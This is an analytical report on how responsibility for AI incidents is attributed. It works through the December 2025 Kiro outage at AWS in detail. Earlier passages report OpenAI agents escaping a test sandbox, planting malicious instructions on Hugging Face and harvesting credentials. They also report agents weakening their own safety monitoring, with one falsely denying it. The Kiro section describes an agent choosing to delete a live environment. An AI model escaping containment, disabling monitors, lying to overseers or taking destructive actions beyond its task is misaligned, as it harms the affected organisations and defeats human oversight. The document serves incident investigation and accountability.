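OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 mostly concern agents it was running itself, so it could rarely blame a customer. The law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) summarised the early account of the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents left their test environment, apparently worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answer to their exercise, and submitted a dataset containing malicious instructions. They then collected credentials and moved through connected systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face eventually identified more than 17,000 related events. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, the agents were intensely focused on the exercise, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

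This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Ferguson's claim, though OpenAI had set the exercise and was running the agents. "Intensely focused" also describes only the agents. Zweifel-Keegan calls them "improperly sandboxed", which directs attention to whoever built the test environment. Both descriptions can be true, and a reader needs both because the first problem calls for better training and the second for a stronger sandbox.

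OpenAI was more open about its uncertainty in October. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that two agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but it had no satisfying explanation. "Over-persistence" mostly renames the behaviour. Admitting that the cause is unknown is more useful, because other investigators then know the question is still open.

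The timing of a disclosure also affects what others can find out. In the Australian case, an agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). After three months, a victim may no longer have logs that could have confirmed or contradicted the company's account.

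### Who reports and who responds

Developers volunteered few of the accounts in public records. *Who Is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan et al., 2025) examined 202 privacy and ethical incidents and found that both developers and users reported too little. In many databases, the first account of an incident therefore comes from a journalist or a victim, and the company's account comes later as a reply to criticism.

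*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database and found that being able to identify a responsible party did not necessarily lead to more accountability. Whether and how anyone responded depended heavily on who had built the technology, who was harmed and how serious the harm was. An investigator should not treat a company's silence as an admission or its apology as proof of cause, because both may depend more on who complained than on what happened.

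### The companies' side

A company that blames user error can be right, and companies have good reasons to distrust outside accounts. They hold the logs, while an outsider often works from a screenshot and an angry post. Some users misconfigure a system and leave that out when they complain. Headlines can also be wrong, as with the deleted Swedish television season.

The reporting party can also have legitimate reasons for withholding evidence. Logs may contain customers' data, and a full description of an attack can help the next attacker. A quick admission may turn out to be wrong, but lawyers treat it as final.

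Disclosure can also bring legal and regulatory scrutiny. After the Hugging Face attack became public, 15 Republican attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents, and Alabama issued its subpoena. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reported that the FTC planned to seek information and testimony from executives at leading developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. Other companies may conclude that disclosing less is safer.

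These reasons justify letting a company speak first and taking its technical evidence seriously, but not accepting a conclusion whose evidence nobody else can examine. If a company blames a user, it can usually publish the relevant default setting, the warning as it appeared on screen and a redacted sequence of commands. If it blames an agent, it can publish the task, the permissions and the first action that exceeded them. When it releases none of these, the accurate entry is "the company attributes the failure to the user" rather than "the user caused the failure".

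### What could make the answers more reliable

Independent investigators are the most direct remedy. In a six-day review of the Hugging Face attack, for example, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, whereas the early account had suggested that they were looking for the answer to their exercise. This finding changes what a developer should examine, from how it stores answer keys to how it designs and explains its tests.

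But OpenAI chose to let the investigators in and controlled what they received, and a less cooperative company could have refused. Investigators who depend on a developer's goodwill for future access also have a reason to be lenient, even if they resist it. A public body needs the legal power to demand logs, interview staff and preserve a model, and it needs people who can understand the evidence. In an open letter that Uuk describes, civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament argue that the most demanding duties in the AI Act rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify those declarations.

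Outside investigators may need protection as well. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the FTC's investigation covers OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the evaluator whose staff helped review the attack. There may be good reasons to question METR, but other evaluators could become less willing to volunteer if helping to investigate an incident brings legal costs.

Confidential reporting would help most with near misses and with problems that only employees can see. An engineer who would not tell the FTC about a missing approval step might tell a body like NASA. But removing names works less well in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, while only a few companies run hundreds of agents in a cybersecurity test, so readers could identify the source of a report even if it named no one. Confidential reports also do little to help a customer who disputes a company's account of a public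 incident.

Accident boards separate safety findings from liability. The Commission's draft instead lists both early warning and accountability among the purposes of the same report. A company's lawyers will then read every sentence about cause as a possible admission, which gives the company a reason to attribute the failure to "unexpected user error."

Separation can hurt the people harmed, who may need the findings to win compensation. A fair version would keep the investigators' analysis of cause out of damages claims but let courts obtain the logs, the settings and the facts discussed in interviews by the usual routes. It would also have to cover regulators, because a company that can't be sued over a safety report but can be fined for it will probably still write defensively.

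Lawmakers could first make a simpler change by requiring a report whenever a serious harm occurs and an AI system was plausibly involved, leaving the question of fault until afterwards. The Commission worries that broad duties would flood authorities with reports that need no action, and some reports would indeed turn out to concern ordinary user mistakes. A short first notice would keep the burden manageable, and the draft already allows incomplete ones. The provider could still argue that the dispatcher misread the screen, and the authority could check that claim by examining the screen.

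## A full attribution worked through: the Kiro outage of December 2025

People outside Amazon have to judge the Kiro outage without seeing the screen, the logs or the company's own analysis. Amazon wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The public evidence consists of a newspaper story based on accounts from unnamed employees and several statements in which Amazon disputes the story. This evidence is thin, but it can support a useful finding if each fact is labeled with its source.

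### Where the two accounts agree

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), built the coding agent Kiro, which it uses internally and sells to customers. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times story of February 2026. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes in mid-December. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours. AWS reportedly treated its AI tools as an extension of whoever ran them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

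Amazon replied in a blog post that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role. In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. The company added that it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

In the table, "documented" means Amazon has publicly acknowledged the point, "reported" means it comes from the newspaper's unnamed sources, and "unknown" means neither side has settled it.

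| Point | The newspaper's sources | Amazon | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went down | AWS cost management features | AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one region | Documented |
| Whether an AI tool was involved | Kiro made the changes | Yes, by "coincidence" | Documented |
| Permissions | Kiro had the engineer's permissions | The engineer's were broader than expected | Documented |
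| The deletion | Kiro chose it | No comment either way | Reported |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" | Reported |
| Second approval | The engineers did not need one | Peer review became mandatory afterwards | Reported, with some support |
| Kiro's own request for approval | The engineers let an agent work "without intervention" | Kiro asks by default | Unknown for this event |

TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's blog post neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. Amazon called another Financial Times claim "entirely false" in the same post, so one might expect it to have denied the deletion too if it had not happened. The missing denial is only weak evidence, because a company can have other reasons for not addressing a claim. Articles in other outlets add no evidence, since they took the claim from the Financial Times. Even the four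 sources may not be independent, if they had all read the same internal report.

Amazon described the affected area as one of 39 regions worldwide in its blog post, and as one of two regions in mainland China in an emailed statement to Reuters, which The Standard carried. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first makes the outage sound much smaller. An investigator can avoid this by naming the service and the region and leaving out the fraction.

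Amazon and the Financial Times's sources both seem to accept that there was a second failure involving AI, but they disagree about which part of the company it hit. The sources placed it in AWS and linked it to Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. Amazon told the newspaper that "In both instances, this was user error, not AI error", a reply quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*. It later denied that any second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

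### What Amazon means by "user error"

Amazon said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon has not said who configured the role. If an administrator configured it months earlier, the engineer who ran Kiro did not make the error that Amazon describes, although most readers will assume that "the user" means that engineer.

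Amazon was also the developer, the deployer and the user's employer, so blaming the user does not move responsibility outside the company. It mainly protects the reputation of a product that Amazon sells. However, Engadget notes that Amazon blamed a bug in its own automation software for a far more disruptive AWS outage in October 2025.

The company used the label again in March 2026, after four serious incidents on its shopping site in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the worst, in which shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours. Amazon replied that AWS was not involved, that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that only one involved AI tools. It said the cause of that one was "unrelated to AI", and that its systems had let a user error have a "broader impact than it should have". In the same statement, Amazon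 said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice, which an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

The March statement shows that Amazon will use "user error" for a chain of events in which an AI tool gave an engineer wrong advice, so the same label in the Kiro case does not rule out that Kiro contributed. The statement is not evidence about what happened in December, because it concerns different systems and people. As an attribution, it is better than the February statement because it includes a condition the company can change, namely how far one person's mistake can spread.

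According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for an internal meeting about the shopping outages. The earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and the later one did not. Someone may have removed the phrase because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing, and we can't tell which from the edit alone.

### Whether any tool could have done it

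Amazon mainly argues that the same issue could have occurred with any developer tool, or with an engineer typing commands by hand. This is a good argument about permissions. If the role allowed someone to delete the live environment, a person, a script or an agent could have deleted it, and a narrower role would have stopped all three.

The argument does not establish how likely the agent and an engineer each were to choose deletion. Suppose that an engineer with this role would delete the live environment in one of every 1,000 such repairs, and the agent in one of every 20. The same role would then be 50 times as dangerous when the agent used it. These figures are invented, but calling the AI tool's involvement a "coincidence" requires some comparison of this kind. If the agent and the engineers chose deletion equally often, Amazon would be right that the tool hardly mattered. According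 to The Decoder, Amazon says it knows of no evidence that its engineers make more errors when they use AI. But Amazon published no figures, and it would see such evidence only if someone had compared the error rates of AI-assisted and manual changes.

"Any developer tool" also groups Kiro with ordinary scripts, which delete an environment because somebody wrote the command to delete it. By the newspaper's account, the engineers gave Kiro a problem, and the agent chose the deletion. An engineer acting manually would at least have had to know that a deletion was about to happen.

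The agent's choice to delete and rebuild the environment was not necessarily strange. Cloud engineers often do this, and on a test system it can be the quickest repair. Kiro may have treated a live environment as disposable, or it may have had the right information but underestimated how long the rebuild would take. The engineer's request may also have suggested the deletion. To decide among these explanations, an investigator would need the prompt, the files in the agent's context and a series of replays. The failed attempt to replicate the outage does not help Amazon, because the researchers had to guess much of the agent's context.

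### Testing each factor

The but-for test requires a specific alternative for each factor. The answers below assume that the newspaper's sources are right about the deletion.

| Factor | Status | Alternative | Would the outage still have happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The role was too broad | Documented | A role that could not delete the live environment | No |
| The agent chose to delete | Reported | Kiro repairs the fault in place, or stops and asks | No, unless the engineer would have chosen deletion too |
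| Nobody had to give a second approval | Reported | A colleague must approve the deletion before it runs | Probably not, if the colleague read the request |
| Kiro's own approval prompt did not prevent the deletion | Reason unknown | The engineer sees the planned deletion and can refuse it | Unknown |
| Managers pressed staff to use AI tools | Target reported, effect unknown | No target | Unknown |

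The first three factors were probably all necessary, so calling any one of them the cause would be arbitrary. Amazon's label covers only the first factor.

Published accounts disagree about the second approval. The Decoder and Tom's Hardware report that the engineers did not need one. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* describes two-person approval as a requirement of Kiro itself, probably confusing AWS's review process with the prompt that Kiro shows its user. Wang and colleagues' taxonomy of agent failures states as fact that the agent bypassed a required two-person approval, citing only an entry in the AIAAIC Repository.

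If AWS required a second approval and the agent got around it, a control failed. If AWS had instead never required one from these engineers, attributing fault means finding out who exempted them. Amazon's announcement that it has since made peer review mandatory fits the second case better.

What happened with Kiro's authorisation prompt may be the most important unknown. Amazon says that users configure which actions Kiro can take and that it asks for authorisation by default. So the engineer may have approved the deletion, someone may have turned the prompt off, or it may have failed to appear. An engineer who clicked "yes" on a message that named the live environment would bear much more of the fault than one who received Kiro with the prompts already off.

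The pressure to adopt AI tools is the weakest of the five factors. According to TechRadar, Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Engadget reported that managers tracked adoption closely, and Gizmodo reported that they steered staff towards Kiro and away from rival tools. The target could explain why an engineer used Kiro, but an engineer can meet it while reading every command. To connect the pressure with the outage, an investigator would need evidence that the engineer felt pressed to let Kiro work alone, such as an interview or deadlines that left no time for review.

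A sixth factor, the cause of the slow recovery, is missing from both accounts. If the environment had come back within ten minutes, few people would have noticed the deletion. Nobody has publicly explained why the interruption lasted 13 hours. The cause could be a missing backup, a slow rebuild or a late alarm, but whatever it was, it contributed to most of the harm.

### One outage in three schemes

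The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) shows how the MIT taxonomy classifies the case. A machine coded the entity as "AI", the intent as "unintentional", the timing as "post-deployment", and the type of risk as "lack of capability or robustness". The entity field records what is "presented as the main cause". The news reports in the entry mostly present Kiro that way, so "AI" is a fair summary of the coverage, but a coder who believed Amazon's rebuttal, which is also attached, would enter "human". The code for lack of capability goes further than the evidence, since nobody outside Amazon knows why the agent chose deletion. The entry also lists Cost Explorer as an implicated AI system, although it was the service that went down.

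The OECD's two schemes give different answers. *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the harm to a "malfunction directly causing operational harm". The text is AI-generated, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as its official view. The entry describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized", although both sides say that the permissions in use allowed them. It also counts the outage as harm to critical infrastructure, which is a loose use of the term for a tool that displays bills.

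The best fit on the reporting form by Perset and colleagues is "contributing factor" for Kiro and "human error: operator" for the misconfigured role. Someone who accepted all of Amazon's account would select only the operator error. Selecting "overreliance" would require evidence of what the engineer saw, which is not yet available.

Wang and colleagues code the case as high autonomy and as an example of "overextension of delegated authority". As they read it, Kiro inherited the engineer's permissions and place in an approval process, so someone who was no longer making the decision satisfied a control meant to involve two people. This code is the most useful one for preventing a repeat, because AWS could turn it into a rule that agents should not inherit their users' exemptions. The code still depends on the disputed claim that a sign-off requirement applied. "Boundary violation" would fit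 as well if the engineer had asked only for a small repair.

The codes differ mainly because the schemes record different things. MIT's field records one main cause, the OECD's form records every link between the system and the harm, and the Wang taxonomy classifies what broke down between the agent and the people around it. All of them rely on much the same press coverage, so the case's listing in three databases should not be counted as independent confirmation.

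### Whether a comparable engineer would have done the same

For the substitution test, a comparable person is an AWS engineer who has the same bug to fix and the same role, and does not know that the role is too broad. Amazon launched Kiro in July 2025, so few people outside the team that built it could have had much more than five months' experience with it.

Some evidence suggests that many such engineers would also have let the agent run. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an Amazon engineer says that people rely on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing. But the company behind the survey sells a tool for checking code, and failing to check code is a different lapse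 from letting an agent delete a live system.

The closest parallel comes from outside Amazon. Nolan describes how engineer Alexey Grigorev used Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. A small setup mistake on a new laptop led the agent to treat the live system as safe to delete, and it erased the site's network, services and database. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support, and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both make and carry out the changes. His case shows that a working engineer can make this mistake without being reckless, but we can't tell from it how common the mistake is, because engineers who stopped their agents in time weren't reported on. Grigorev was also apparently working on his own site, with no large employer to provide a reviewer.

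A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", which could count against the engineer. But if they were, people with more authority could also have foreseen them and required a second approval. The employee also said this after the event, when outages look easier to predict. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at a healthcare technology company, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access to live systems without peer review, "AI or not", which is a criticism more of how AWS granted access than of the person who had it.

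The result of the test is "unsure". AWS could get a firmer answer by giving the same task to a dozen of its other engineers. The result would count against the engineer if the logs showed that they had approved a prompt that named the live environment, or had turned off prompts in breach of a rule. The person who configured the role and the manager who decided that these engineers needed no reviewer should each go through the same test.

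### What the repairs suggest

After the outage, AWS introduced what Amazon calls "numerous safeguards", including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Decoder also reports staff training. In The Decoder's view, these measures are hard to reconcile with a finding of user error alone.

AWS added peer review as well as correcting the wrong role, which showed it thought it could also stop one person, or one person's agent, from altering a live system alone. If the role had been the whole problem, correcting it would have been enough, so the added review supports listing the missing review as a contributing factor. It does not settle whether Kiro or the engineer was at fault, since a reviewer can catch either one's mistake, and Amazon can reasonably say that the measure fits its argument about manual actions. Adding review is also not an admission of negligence, because a company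 may fix a problem it had no reason to suspect beforehand, and treating every fix as a confession would discourage fixes.

"Peer review for production access" could mean that a colleague approves each change, or only that a colleague approves who gets access. In the second case, an engineer with approved access could still let an agent delete the environment. Amazon has not announced a separate limit on what agents may delete, though its "numerous" safeguards may include one.

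Such a limit need not interrupt much work. In August 2026, a developer on Kiro's own team described an agent that investigates alarms on the service. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data and that the team can require approval for the rest. An agent that repairs bugs has to make more changes, so its user would see more approval requests. But a rule that covered only deletions of live environments would interrupt very few tasks, and it would work whether the agent or the engineer had misunderstood the environment.

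### The finding

Amazon's one-line version is that the outage was "the result of user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It identifies one documented factor, while "not AI" goes beyond any evidence that Amazon has published. A finding that keeps the documented and the reported facts apart takes about 150 words:

- **Sequence:** In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers reportedly let the Kiro agent change a live system, and it deleted the environment to rebuild it. AWS Cost Explorer was down in one mainland China region, reportedly for 13 hours.
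- **Contributing factors:** *AWS as deployer:* an overly broad role (documented); no required second approval (reported). *AWS as developer:* Kiro's choice to delete (reported; reason undetermined). *Engineer:* let Kiro work without intervening (reported; what the screen showed is unknown).
- **Confidence:** High for the role, moderate for the deletion and the missing approval, low for any effect of adoption targets.
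- **Accountability:** AWS answers for the outage as developer, deployer and employer. The public evidence does not support a finding of fault against the engineer.
- **Corrective action:** AWS says it has made peer review mandatory for production access. It should also require separate approval before an agent deletes a live environment, and test that control by replaying the incident.
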